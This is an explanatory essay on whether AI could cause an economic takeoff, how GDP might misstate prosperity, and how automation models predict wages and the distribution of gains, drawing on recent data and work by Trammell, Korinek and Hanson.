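AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), for which Kokotajlo was the contact, checks whether a fast takeoff would be unprecedented. It extends Christiano's test to any number of years, n, by searching history for cases where world output doubled in n years without having previously doubled in 4n years or less.

They found two apparent cases:

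- Output doubled in 1,000 years between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000.
- It doubled in 6,000 years between 10,000 and 4000 BC, and had probably never doubled in 24,000. At the rate of growth just before this period, a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years.

The second case roughly coincides with the beginning of farming. The Industrial Revolution is not on the list, because each doubling in that period took more than a quarter as long as the one before it. A much faster version of the Industrial Revolution would count as a slow takeoff.

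The three centuries after 1300 come close to passing the test. Output doubled in that time and had not doubled in the 1,200 years just before. But it had fallen between 1100 and 1300, and it had already doubled within an earlier 1,200-year period, so the case fails.

These results are weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view. The figures come mostly from DeLong's rough estimates, and there are so few of them that a doubling could easily be off by thousands of years. If the cases are real, they show that economic growth can change pace without the intermediate stage Christiano expects, but even the faster of the two took a millennium, so they don't show that this can happen within a few years.

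### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

AI has improved quickly and at a fairly steady pace. Epoch AI gives GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, a score of 167 on its Capabilities Index, up from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025. That is about 16 points a year, close to Epoch's estimate of 14 or 15 a year since 2024. This steady pace fits Christiano's view. It is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky's, because he expects the break at a threshold that nobody has crossed.

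AI's role in research has changed much faster, at least by one company's account. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind these figures. Such estimates warrant caution. Sarma and colleagues cite a METR trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

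Revenue has also grown fast. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News, and The Business Times put it above $40 billion in August 2026. Reuters, citing a single source, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $65 billion by the end of July. In 2021 Christiano guessed that Codex, OpenAI's early programming assistant, would start at less than $10 million a year and then double annually. OpenAI's total revenue has grown faster than that, though it covers much more than programming. Yudkowsky said that if he bet on a big jump in income, he would choose a lightly regulated field such as Codex's.

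Investment in AI is approaching the scale that Christiano described. According to Sarma and colleagues, the largest technology companies spend more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure, and Tom's Hardware reports that four of them planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026 on capital investment of all kinds. Christiano had predicted rapidly increasing investment and imagined that AI research would eventually attract trillions. Yudkowsky said that investment and revenue on that scale sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model, because he expected regulation to keep AI from earning that much. The spending is some evidence against this prediction, although AI revenue is still far below a trillion dollars.

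Many firms now use AI, but most use it lightly. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, had GPT-6 Astra chart the Census Bureau's figures on AI use up to 22 October. Among American firms with at least 250 employees, 40.7% had used AI in the previous two weeks, compared with 23.8% of firms with 20 to 49 employees. Both shares rose steadily through 2026. In 2025 they were between 7% and 13%, depending on firm size, but the Bureau broadened its question in November 2025, which may explain much of the jump.

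*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had not changed productivity or employment at their firms over the past three years, although 69% of the firms used it. Executives who used AI regularly averaged an hour and a half a week. The surveyed executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or less than half a percentage point a year.

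Official figures look similar. American output per hour grew by 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026), slightly below the 2.4% average for the three years to mid-2026. The higher figure in the Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) is one quarter's growth expressed as an annual rate. Such figures move a lot, and the Bureau has just revised the second quarter's from 1.4% to 2.1%. Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019, but the later period began well before most firms used AI.

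Growth has stayed ordinary while AI has improved quickly, as Yudkowsky predicted. This is only weak evidence for his view, because Christiano's model predicts the same thing at this stage. OpenAI and Anthropic together earn a little over $100 billion a year, or about 0.1% of world output. If that amount tripled every year and people kept producing as much as before, AI would add about 0.2 percentage points to world growth in 2027, 0.6 in 2028, 1.8 in 2029 and more than 5 in 2030.

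The calculation is rough, because competition could keep the companies' revenue well below the value of what they produce, or AI could replace workers who then produce less. But it suggests that output data will do little to distinguish the two views before about 2029. Until then, the share of AI research that AI does may be more informative. Sarma and colleagues suggest that forecasters who expect slow progress should revise their assumptions if that share passes 50%. If it did, and world output was still growing by 3% a year in 2030, Christiano's early acceleration would look much less likely, and steady growth would be weak evidence against a coming takeoff.

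## Whether GDP can measure prosperity across such a change

Kokotajlo objects that GDP may respond too late to warn anyone. Philip Trammell, a growth economist, thinks it may not respond at all, however carefully statisticians measure it. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026), he accepts that GDP is a good guide to how well people live when comparing countries, good years with bad ones, or distant periods in one country's history, but denies that it is a good guide when comparing possible futures. Given two possible versions of 2046, he thinks we should often hope for the one with slower growth.

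### How statisticians compute real growth

Apples and haircuts have no common unit, so statisticians average growth rates instead of adding quantities. If s is a good's share of all spending and g is the growth of its quantity, then

real growth = s₁ × g₁ + s₂ × g₂ + … and so on for every good

The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2002) gives the example of an economy that spends half its money on computers and half on oranges. If computer output grows 10% a year and orange output stays the same, real GDP grows 5%.

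Statisticians have to update the shares constantly. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Chain-type indexes*, American statisticians calculate each year's growth with weights from that year and an adjacent one, and then link the years into a chain. An older method valued everything at the prices of a single base year. Under that method, computers in the example would make up more and more of the total, and measured growth would rise from 5% towards 10% even though neither industry's growth rate had changed. Chaining solves this, but it also means that a good's growth counts only in proportion to what people spend on it at the time.

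### When growth in output is growth in well-being

This average tracks well-being exactly if everyone has the same tastes and spends in the same proportions at every income. Economists call such tastes homothetic. Shoppers buy each good until the last dollar spent on it benefits them as much as the last dollar spent on anything else, so prices reflect what a little more of each good is worth to them. With homothetic tastes, a single number can represent how well off people are, and it doubles when every quantity doubles. Trammell shows that the share-weighted average of growth rates is then the growth rate of that number. The number depends only on what people have now, not on the order in which they got it.

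Real tastes are not like this. A starving man spends a larger share of his money on food than a billionaire does, and people with the same income want different things, so the order of events matters.

Suppose that wine lovers have 90% of the money in one year and bread lovers have 90% in the next, and that each group buys only its favourite. Over the two years, the output of both goods doubles. If wine doubles in the first year and bread in the second, each good doubles while it takes 90% of spending, and measured output rises about 3.5-fold. If bread doubles first, each good doubles while it takes 10% of spending, and measured output rises by 15%. Both histories end with the same goods in the same hands. More generally, Trammell said in an interview with Epoch AI that unless tastes are homothetic, stable and common to everyone, some rearrangement of events between the same start and end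 can produce any growth figure.

### Food and string quartets

Trammell's main example begins with an economy that produces only food, whose supply grows by 5% a year. Someone then invents the string quartet, and the supply of performances grows by 1% a year. People can get only a limited amount out of either good in a day.

As a numerical example, suppose the benefit of each good is c / (1 + c), where c is its quantity. This is one case of the formula Trammell uses, and it means neither good can add more than 1 to well-being. People start with one unit of each.

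| Year | Food | Quartets | Food's share of spending | GDP growth | Well-being | Well-being without quartets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 3.0% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 11.5 | 1.6 | 24% | 2.0% | 1.54 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 132 | 2.7 | 4% | 1.1% | 1.72 | 0.99 |

Without quartets, GDP would have grown by 5% a year throughout. People are better off with quartets in every year, since they have the same amount of food plus the music. But as food becomes plentiful, spending shifts to quartets, whose output grows slowly, and this slows GDP growth, as in Baumol's cost disease. Even with a perfect index that counted the arrival of quartets as a rise in GDP of about 3.5-fold, GDP after a century would be only about 26 times its level before they arrived, compared with 132 times if nobody had invented them.

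Now suppose that people lose the quartets in year 100. They have 132 times as much food as they started with and nothing else, as if there had never been any quartets. Yet GDP is about 8% of its starting level, because nearly all spending was on quartets when they disappeared.

Trammell uses a longer list of goods to explain why people trust GDP. Food grows at 5% a year, the next good at half that rate, the next at a third, and so on. If people invent n goods, growth settles at 5/n per cent, so more inventions always mean slower growth and a better life. Even in this world, richer countries would be better places to live at any given time, a bad harvest would lower both GDP and well-being, and people would be better off in later centuries, when GDP was higher. All the familiar evidence for GDP would still hold, but using GDP to choose between possible futures would lead to the wrong choice.

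### How prosperity and GDP could come apart

Prosperity could therefore explode even if GDP doesn't. Suppose AI leads people to invent ten goods from Trammell's list instead of two. If each good can add at most 1 to well-being, the highest possible level rises from 2 to 10, while long-run growth falls from 2.5% to 0.5% a year. Jones and Tonetti's weak links hold back growth because machines can't yet do certain tasks well enough, but new goods can hold back measured growth even when machines do every task.

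The argument holds only if output of the new goods grows slowly, and for many of them it does not. Semiconductor output, for example, has grown much faster than that of live music. Trammell offers two reasons why more variety might still slow growth: researchers who work on more goods have less time for each, and producers who learn by doing learn slowly while a good is still expensive and rare. But he accepts that machines working at a hundred times human speed might produce the next thousand years of inventions, including the slow-growing ones, in ten years.

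GDP could also explode without much gain in prosperity. In the food economy without quartets, suppose food rises from 132 units to a million. GDP rises about 7,600-fold and well-being by less than 1%. Trammell made the same point to Epoch AI about an imaginary Mongol economy that consumes only horses. However many horses people had, their lives might never be as good as a middle-class American's, but an index that doubles whenever the number of horses doubles would eventually pass any American income. (GDP per person can also rise while most people gain nothing.)

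Trammell's forecast shows that he thinks GDP is only loosely tied to the underlying change. He expects that machines will probably automate everything eventually. His central estimate of growth after that is six or seven orders of magnitude above today's rate, and he bases it on octopuses, some of which can multiply 250,000-fold in a year. Yet he gives an even chance that measured growth never exceeds about ten times its present rate, roughly the usual threshold for explosive growth. About two-thirds of that chance comes from the possibility that goods in fixed supply, such as natural beaches, historical artefacts and human company, could permanently take up most spending. He doesn't claim to be skilled at weighing such possibilities, so these odds are best read as a measure of his uncertainty.

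### What a steady 2% line could hide

If a singularity means an abrupt change in the economy, 2% growth by definition cannot continue through one, provided the change shows up in GDP. Trammell has built a model in which the change never shows up in GDP.

Trammell's example has an endless series of goods, each of which becomes free on its own date, as copies of *The Canterbury Tales* already have online. A good's price per unit equals i, the number of periods until it becomes free, so the price falls to zero and the quantity people can afford goes to infinity. With the tastes Trammell assumes, people buy −ln i units of the good, which takes up a share −4 × i × ln i of their spending, and the quantity they buy grows at a rate of −1 / (i × ln i). Multiplying the share by the growth rate gives the good's contribution to GDP growth, which is 4 whatever i is. People buy only goods that will become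 free within one period, so these contributions add up to growth of 4 per period for ever. If a period lasts 200 years, GDP grows by 2% a year.

Every good in this economy has its own mathematical singularity, but total output grows at a constant rate. Well-being rises by the same amount in each period, so prosperity does not explode. The example shows only that steady overall growth can consist of explosive growth in individual goods, as long as spending always moves on to goods that have not yet reached their singularity.

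Trammell tentatively guesses that something like this helps explain why growth in the richest countries has been so constant. If so, it would partly explain why electricity and computers did not change the trend. It would also make the trend weaker evidence against a singularity, since GDP growth might stay constant through one.

### The price of light

Artificial light is the best-documented case of a gain that official figures missed. In *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, Nordhaus (1994) calculated the price of light itself and compared it with a traditional price index. He found that the traditional method had understated growth in the output of light since the early nineteenth century by a factor of 900 to 1,600. By his estimates, which Human Progress reproduces, 1,000 lumen-hours cost 5.4 hours of work in 1800, 0.22 hours in 1900 and 0.00012 hours, or less than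 half a second, in 1992.

How much this changes the history of living standards depends on light's share of spending. Equitable Growth's *Understanding Economic Growth* (2014) cites an estimate that the world has spent about 0.72% of its GDP on light for 300 years. At that share, correcting the error Nordhaus identified adds only about 5% to the whole rise in income since 1800. Econlife (2018) puts the share at 4% of income for a middle-class urban household in 1800, falling to under 1% by the 1990s. Even a constant 4% share would add only about a third. Nordhaus's suggestion that true growth has been much faster therefore depends on similar errors for many other goods.

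The history of light also illustrates Trammell's point that near-explosive growth in one good can barely raise measured total consumption, even when statisticians count it correctly. *Seven centuries of energy services* reports that people in the United Kingdom each used 6,500 times as much light in 2000 as in 1800, while GDP per person was 15 times as high. If light takes 0.72% of spending, even a perfect index would record that 6,500-fold increase as a gain of less than 7% in total consumption.

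### Measuring well-being by the value of staying alive

*When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) proposes a measure that needs no list of goods. People regularly trade money against small risks of death, for example when they accept a dangerous job for higher pay. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year for a job that kills one more worker in every 10,000, they implicitly value a life at $10 million (*Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI*, from the newsletter Faster, Please!). Economists call this figure the value of a statistical life.

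What people would pay to avoid a risk of death depends on how good they expect the rest of their lives to be, and on how much a dollar is worth to them:

value of a statistical life = remaining lifetime well-being / benefit of one more dollar

Nobody can observe the benefit of a dollar, but interest rates reveal how it changes. If people can earn 5% by waiting a year and are impatient enough to want only 1% for waiting, they will save until they expect a dollar next year to do them about 4% less good than a dollar now. This gives

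growth of lifetime well-being = growth of the value of a statistical life + impatience − interest rate

New medicines, cleaner air, political freedom and goods that nobody had imagined all count automatically, in so far as they make people want to stay alive. The formula also works with ordinary dollars, so it doesn't need a price index. With impatience at 1%, Trammell and Jones get these yearly rates for the United States in their slides of March 2026:

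| Period | Value of a statistical life | Interest rate | Lifetime well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1950 | 10.6% | 1.5% | 10.1% |
| 1950–1960 | 3.2% | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| 1960–1970 | 11.5% | 5.2% | 7.4% |
| 1970–1980 | 9.6% | 7.5% | 3.0% |
| 1980–2024 | 3.4% | 4.9% | −0.5% |

Lifetime well-being rises about sevenfold over the whole period, or fivefold if one assumes that the value of a life rises in step with income. It only about doubles under the conventional method, which assumes that people get less and less out of extra consumption and ignores new kinds of goods.

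Taken literally, the last row means that American lives got about 20% worse between 1980 and 2024, which few people would believe. The figures up to 1980 come from a study of census data and the 2024 figure comes from the Department of Transportation, so the fall may partly reflect a mismatch between sources. The choice of interest rate matters even more. Trammell and Jones add one percentage point to the rate on short-term government debt, but if the right addition is four points, lifetime well-being has fallen by more than half since 1940.

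Changing attitudes to death could also distort the measure. Trammell and Jones point out, in a passage the newsletter quotes, that the value of a life may have risen because fewer people believe in heaven. If machines took over all dangerous work, economists would also lose the wage data that many estimates of the value of a life rely on.

### The case for keeping GDP

Many complaints about GDP are reasons to improve the statistic rather than abandon it. Trammell himself lists repairs that would work if tastes were homothetic. Statisticians can survey people about how much they would need to be paid to give up a free app, and can put a value on home cooking, leisure or better weather. These repairs don't solve the problem of the quartets, but they would count many of the gains that Nordhaus had in mind.

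GDP is also standardised, as the Cato Institute points out, so people can compare countries and years without first agreeing on what makes life good. The economists Hulten and Nakamura argue for using GDP to measure the size of the economy and other measures to track well-being.

No alternative to GDP has won general acceptance. *Beyond GDP?* (Jones and Klenow, 2010) combines consumption with leisure, mortality and inequality, but Trammell objects that any index built on real consumption depends, as real consumption does, on the order of events. *Population and Welfare* (Adhami, Bils and colleagues, 2024) also counts the number of people alive. It finds that 1% more people adds nearly as much to social welfare as 3% more consumption for everyone, though whether that is right is a question for moral philosophy.

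For the next few years, while most of what people buy is familiar, GDP remains a reasonable guide to living standards. Over a longer period, or through a very abrupt change, Trammell thinks no single number will be enough. He would use energy consumption to measure how fast people are using up the universe's resources, an improved version of the value-of-life measure for how well off they are, and perhaps GDP for how fast the world seems to them to be changing.

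Other statistics might reveal a singularity while GDP looked normal. Nordhaus proposed watching the share of income going to owners of capital, which should rise if machines are replacing people. Trammell told Epoch AI that he had updated Nordhaus's indicators and found them as flat as before. But he warned that if an intelligence explosion began in software, the indicators might not move until it was well under way.

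## Who would gain if output exploded

Nordhaus proposed the share of income going to owners of capital as a warning sign of a singularity. That share would also determine who benefits from one. American workers' share of income has so far been fairly stable, so wages and income per person have risen more or less together. According to Korinek and colleagues, the workers' share fell by little more than four percentage points in the four decades after 1980. If machines took over most work, average income could soar while most people's incomes stalled or fell.

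### Why wages can fall while output rises

In a competitive market, employers pay workers roughly what one more worker would add to output, which can be far less than average output per worker. Suppose ten people and a thousand robots produce $50 million of goods a year, or $5 million per person. If the owner can replace any of the ten by renting one more robot for $10,000 a year, none of them will earn much more than $10,000.

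In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) apply this reasoning to a whole economy. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform every task people can. In their model, tasks differ in how much computing power they require, and machines gradually become able to do harder ones. Tasks are poor substitutes for each other, as in Jones and Tonetti's model.

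For a simple example using their formula for output, suppose there are nine machines for every worker, a machine is as good as a worker at any task it can do, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. Output and wages are in multiples of what a worker would produce without machines.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
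| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.2 | 90% |
| 70% | 6.9 | 4.3 | 62% |
| 80% | 9.0 | 3.2 | 36% |
| 90% | 10.0 | 1.0 | 10% |
| 100% | 10.0 | 1.0 | 10% |

Automation raises wages at first, because people can concentrate on fewer tasks while machines do the others. Wages peak when machines can do about 68% of tasks. After that, displaced workers crowd into the few tasks left, and each extra worker adds less. At 90%, an extra worker would add just as much by doing a machine's job, so the wage equals the rent on one machine. As the share of tasks machines can do rises from 70% to 90%, output rises by 44% and wages fall by 77%.

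Wages collapse before machines can do everything. The collapse is complete when machines' share of tasks reaches K / (K + L), where K is the number of machines and L the number of workers. This threshold doesn't depend directly on the elasticity of substitution. Weak-link tasks can hold back growth for decades, but they don't protect the wages of the people who do them if too many people compete for that work.

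### The race between automation and investment

More machines per worker would postpone the collapse. With 99 machines per worker instead of nine, wages would not reach the floor until machines could do 99% of tasks. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation, which shrinks people's share of tasks, and investment, which adds machines. With their illustrative values, the stock of machines can grow by 18% a year in the long run, which gives these results:

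| Yearly fall in people's share of tasks | Long-run wage growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 15% | 6% |
| More than 18% | none, after a collapse |

The first row is the business-as-usual scenario, in which output and wages both grow at about 2%. Automation could be several times faster and workers would still gain, as long as investment kept up. The 18% reflects very productive machines. If the stock of machines could grow by only 4% a year, wages would grow fastest when people's share of tasks fell by 2% a year, and would collapse if that share fell by more than 4% a year.

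In all these cases, people always keep some tasks. If machines can instead do every task by some date, wages collapse however much people save. Korinek and Suh simulate full automation after five years and after 20 years, the range the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023 for the arrival of AGI. In the five-year simulation, wages collapse after about three years. In both, output eventually grows by 18% a year.

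Another scenario combines a burst of automation with a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year, once investors have built enough machines to make workers scarce again. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) summarises these scenarios and points out that wages can fall even if full automation never comes.

Rising wages would not be a reliable sign that workers' incomes were secure. If investment could respond instantly, wages would rise until machines took over the last task and then drop all at once.

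### What could keep wages rising

Some jobs might stay with humans even after machines could do them. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. If there were enough of these jobs, workers would stay scarce and wages could keep growing. But this protection might not last, because people may find it hard to justify keeping human judges if machines are plainly fairer.

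A government could also slow automation. In the 20-year scenario, a government trying to maximise wage growth would start restricting automation after about 14 years, and wages would then rise exponentially instead of collapsing. But the economy would eventually give up almost all the output it could have had, and taxing a fraction of that output would pay for far more than the protected wages.

Automated research could raise wages too. In one version of the model, output and wages both go to infinity at a finite date, although workers' share of income shrinks. This result depends on the assumption that better technology improves people's work as much as machines' work. If research improved only the machines, an extra worker would add no more output than before, and wages would stay at the floor while output exploded.

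Scarce natural resources make the outlook for wages worse. When Korinek and Suh assume that a fixed input, such as minerals, earns a tenth of all income, wages in the business-as-usual scenario peak after about ten years and reach the floor after 25. The fixed input lowers the return on additional machines, so investors no longer build them fast enough to keep up with automation. The owners of the fixed input still receive a tenth of output. Korinek and Suh expect both automated research and scarce inputs to matter, but they have not modeled them together.

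The average wage can also hide a divide between workers. If some people can do harder tasks than others, a shrinking group at the top may earn ever more, while everyone whose skills machines have matched earns only what it would cost to have a machine do the same work.

### Anthropic's three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues apply a similar task model to the American economy. They divide workers into those in cognitive occupations and all others, such as electricians. Cognitive occupations cover management, professional, sales and office work, and employ 62% of workers. In the model, AI affects only the tasks in these occupations. Each scenario sets how many of those tasks AI can affect, how often people use it for them, how much it raises productivity, how often it replaces workers instead of helping them, how many new tasks it creates, and how easily displaced workers find jobs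 in other occupations.

All figures in this table are for 2030. The percentages with a sign compare the scenario with an economy without AI.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Wages in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
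| Total labour income | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total capital income | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The 81% rise in capital income is consistent with the paper's other figures. Capital's share of income rises from 40.0% to 54.8%, and GDP is 32.4% higher, so capital income is 0.548 × 1.324 / 0.400 = 1.81 times what it would have been. An investor with a given amount of capital earns only 28% more, because the net return is 8.3% instead of 6.5%. The rest of the rise goes to whoever pays for the additional chips, machines and buildings, which give the economy 56% more capital.

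In the extreme scenario, workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI. The average wage among people with jobs is 9.7% higher, but about 8% fewer people are employed. Total labour income therefore keeps growing by about 2% a year while GDP growth climbs to 15%. By this measure, steady growth is compatible with an economic explosion. But cognitive workers as a group earn 31% less than they would have without AI, and other workers' combined gain is nearly as large as that loss.

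The 11.5% fall in cognitive wages depends on how quickly pay adjusts, and Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that economists have no agreed figure for that speed. If wages adjusted at once, they would be 42% lower than without AI, and only 2.6% of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If wages adjusted very slowly, they would be 2.8% higher, but cognitive workers would still lose as a group because 24% of them would be unemployed.

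Wages depend on investment here as much as in Korinek and Suh's model. If the supply of capital responded only a third as strongly to higher returns as assumed, the average wage in the extreme scenario would be 9.2% lower than without AI. If investors supplied any amount of capital at the usual return, the average wage would be 30% higher than without AI.

The scenarios' most important omission for wages is robots. Electricians and nurses gain in the extreme scenario because AI makes the rest of the economy more productive but can't do their work. If robots could do it, these workers might lose their gains, and displaced office workers would have fewer jobs to move into. The scenarios also stop in 2030, when people still do about 70% of today's human work, so they don't cover a stage at which machines could do nearly all of it.

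Korinek and colleagues also leave out recessions, financial crises, political responses, catastrophic risks and the possibility that job losses reduce spending and cause further job losses. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a guide for general readers, lists criticisms from economists who reviewed a draft. Some questioned whether the occupations most exposed to AI would shrink at all, and some thought the extreme scenario was more of a thought experiment. More than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

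Workers' share may already be falling. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* reports that it reached a record low of 53% in the second quarter of 2026. Korinek and colleagues start from 60%, so the two figures are presumably defined differently. Neither figure shows that AI caused the decline.

### Copied minds on subsistence wages

Hanson describes a much more extreme economy in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*. An "em", short for emulation, is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and work as that person would. Once engineers can make one, they can copy it as easily as any other software. Hanson expects output to double every few weeks or months, because the economy can add workers as quickly as it can build computers.

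Copying also keeps wages low. Whenever an em earns more than it costs to run, someone can profit by making another copy. The number of ems grows until their wages barely cover hardware, energy and cooling. Population growth works the same way in Kremer's theory, where better technology supports more people without making any of them richer. But ems could adjust within days rather than the centuries that farming populations took.

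People could not earn a living by competing with ems. If a copy of an excellent lawyer cost $1 an hour to run, human lawyers could not charge much more for the same work. Hanson expects people to live on their investments instead, and those who owned a stake in the em economy could become very rich. People without assets, insurance or charity would be destitute.

Whether living standards rise in this world depends on whether ems are counted. If output and the number of ems both double every month, both grow about 4,000-fold in a year. Output per human grows by the same factor, but output per mind barely changes once ems far outnumber people. How much humans gain also depends on how much they own. They become about 4,000 times richer if they keep the same share of the economy's wealth, but gain nothing if that share halves every month.

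Hanson imagines ems living at subsistence and working most of their waking hours, but in pleasant virtual surroundings and without hunger or disease. If they are conscious and their lives are worth living, someone who values the number of good lives might see enormous progress. Someone who cares about the average living standard would see none, and someone who thinks ems feel nothing would consider only the humans.

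Nobody is close to emulating a human brain, and Hanson's forecast of such rapid growth is highly speculative. But the argument about wages also applies to AI systems that could do human jobs. They too would be cheap to copy, and competition would push the price of their work towards the cost of running them.

### How ownership changes the result

In Korinek and Suh's main model, a representative household supplies all the labour and owns all the machines. The household doesn't suffer from a collapse in wages, because it collects the machines' income instead. Real households own very different amounts of capital, so the same collapse could make some of them rich and others poor.

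Anthropic's extreme scenario illustrates this. Suppose that without AI, each of the first three households below would have received 90% of its income from work and 10% from investments. Their investments stay the same size and earn the scenario's higher return, and there are no taxes or benefits.

| Household | Income in 2030, relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Office worker who keeps her job | −8% |
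| Office worker who loses her job | −87% |
| Electrician | +33% |
| Investor who does not work | +28% |

Korinek and colleagues calculate that the economy would gain nearly three times what cognitive workers would lose, more than enough to compensate them. A transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, would restore those workers' total income.

The gains from less impressive AI could be harder to share. Korinek and colleagues also consider a case in which AI is no more productive than in the substantial scenario but replaces far more workers, while investment responds weakly. GDP is then 7.2% higher than without AI, and compensating cognitive workers would take 84% of the gain. Machines only slightly cheaper than the workers they replace shift a lot of income to their owners but add little output.

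### Whether the gains would be shared

Optimists argue that an explosion in output would make generosity very cheap. Paying every American $20,000 a year would cost about 24% of today's average income of $85,000. If income per person rose tenfold, which would take about 14 years at 18% growth, the same payment would cost 2.4%. Even owners who cared little about other people might accept such a small tax to avoid unrest, and a few generous ones could pay for a great deal.

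But the money might buy less than it seems to. Machines could make food, clothes and entertainment almost free, but they couldn't make more land in San Francisco. If rents rose with the incomes of the rich, a fixed payment would buy less and less housing. A payment that rose with GDP would avoid some of this, but its cost would not fall as a share of GDP.

The pessimistic argument is that workers would lose their power to demand a share of output, which they have because employers and governments need them. In the example with nine machines per worker, a strike by all workers would stop all output as long as even one essential task needed people. Even after competition had driven wages down to the floor, workers who acted together could therefore bargain for much more than the market paid. Once machines could do every task, the same strike would reduce output by only 10%, or by 1% with 99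 machines per worker.

In a democracy, people without capital could still vote, and they would outnumber those with a lot of it. But a government that raised most of its revenue from a few companies might be more afraid of losing them than of losing voters. If machines also did the work of soldiers and police, the government would depend even less on ordinary people's cooperation. So the gains might not be shared even as sharing them became cheaper, because workers would be losing the power to insist on it.

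Hinton expects AI to "make a few people much richer and most people poorer", and he blames capitalism rather than the technology. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues quote him in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) to support their view that an economy devoted to endless growth is likely to misuse advanced AI. If machines replaced most workers, O'Neill and colleagues would want a wealth tax and a universal basic income, partly so that people could still afford what the machines produced.

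While the race between automation and investment continues, a capital tax that discouraged investment would leave fewer machines per worker, so wages could collapse sooner. This objection would largely disappear after full automation, because wages in Korinek and Suh's main model would no longer depend on the number of machines. The tax could still slow growth, however. A tax on land or minerals would be safer at either stage, since owners can't respond by supplying less land.

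Redistribution through national taxes might not reach everyone who lost out. O'Neill and colleagues point out that workers in poorer countries do much of the poorly paid work behind AI, such as labelling data, while a few companies in richer countries capture most of the value. An American basic income would not help a call-centre worker in Manila replaced by a machine in Virginia.

Governments could instead give everyone a stake in the economy before wages fall. People with shares in a broad fund would receive more income as profits rose, without needing a new vote each year. But poor people might sell their shares early, and a fund limited to today's companies could miss the ones that ended up owning the machines. The shares would also keep their value only if the law protected them, and if machines had replaced most workers, their former employers would have less reason to support that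 law.

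## How one person can hold both expectations

Someone may buy shares in case machines take over most work and also plan her pension assuming 2% growth. She is preparing for two futures, which is sensible if she thinks either could happen. Whether she can say she *expects* both depends on what she means by "expect".

The expected outcome can mean the most likely one. It can also mean the median, which the true figure is as likely to exceed as to fall below. Statisticians usually mean the average of all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. These three are nearly the same number for tomorrow's temperature, but they can be far apart for income after a possible singularity.

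### A 25-year example

Suppose someone gives the following invented probabilities to three futures, which loosely match the orange, red and purple lines on the Dallas Fed's chart.

| Next 25 years | Probability | Income at the end (today = 1) | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% growth throughout | 70% | 1.64 | 1.15 |
| Ten years at 2%, then fifteen at 15% | 20% | 9.92 | 1.98 |
| Extinction | 10% | 0 | 0 |
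| Average | | 3.13 | |

The most likely outcome is 1.64. This is also the median, because 10% of the probability lies below it and 20% lies above it. The average is 3.13, equivalent to growth of about 4.7% a year. She can therefore truthfully say both that she expects growth of 2% and that she expects income to triple.

Income doesn't triple in any of her three futures. Nearly two-thirds of the average comes from a boom she gives only a one in five chance.

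The average also barely reflects the chance of extinction. If she ruled out extinction and gave its 10% to steady growth, average income would rise only from 3.13 to 3.30, or from 4.7% growth a year to 4.9%. The change is small because extinction can only reduce income to zero, while a boom can multiply it many times over. If she doubled the chance of extinction to 20%, raising the chance of a boom from 20% to 22% would keep the average the same.

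The median is no better, because it would stay at 1.64 even if she moved probability from steady growth to extinction until extinction had a 49% chance. Knowing what she thinks about the future requires all three probabilities.

### How much extinction risk faster growth could justify

Averaging incomes treats an extra dollar as worth the same to a billionaire as to a poor person. Jones (2023) drops this assumption in *The A.I. Dilemma*, where he asks when a society should accept some risk of extinction in return for faster growth. He imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10% for every year people use it, but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. He made up the 1% figure for illustration.

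Let g be the yearly growth, δ the yearly chance of extinction, and v the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Another year of using the AI is worth the risk as long as

δ × v < g

Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and each consume about $40,000 a year, so v, the ratio of the two, is about 6. A 1% chance of extinction is then as bad as losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain from using the AI. But v rises as people get richer, because they have more to live for and an extra dollar matters less to them. They should stop using the AI when v reaches 10, because the risk then cancels out the gain.

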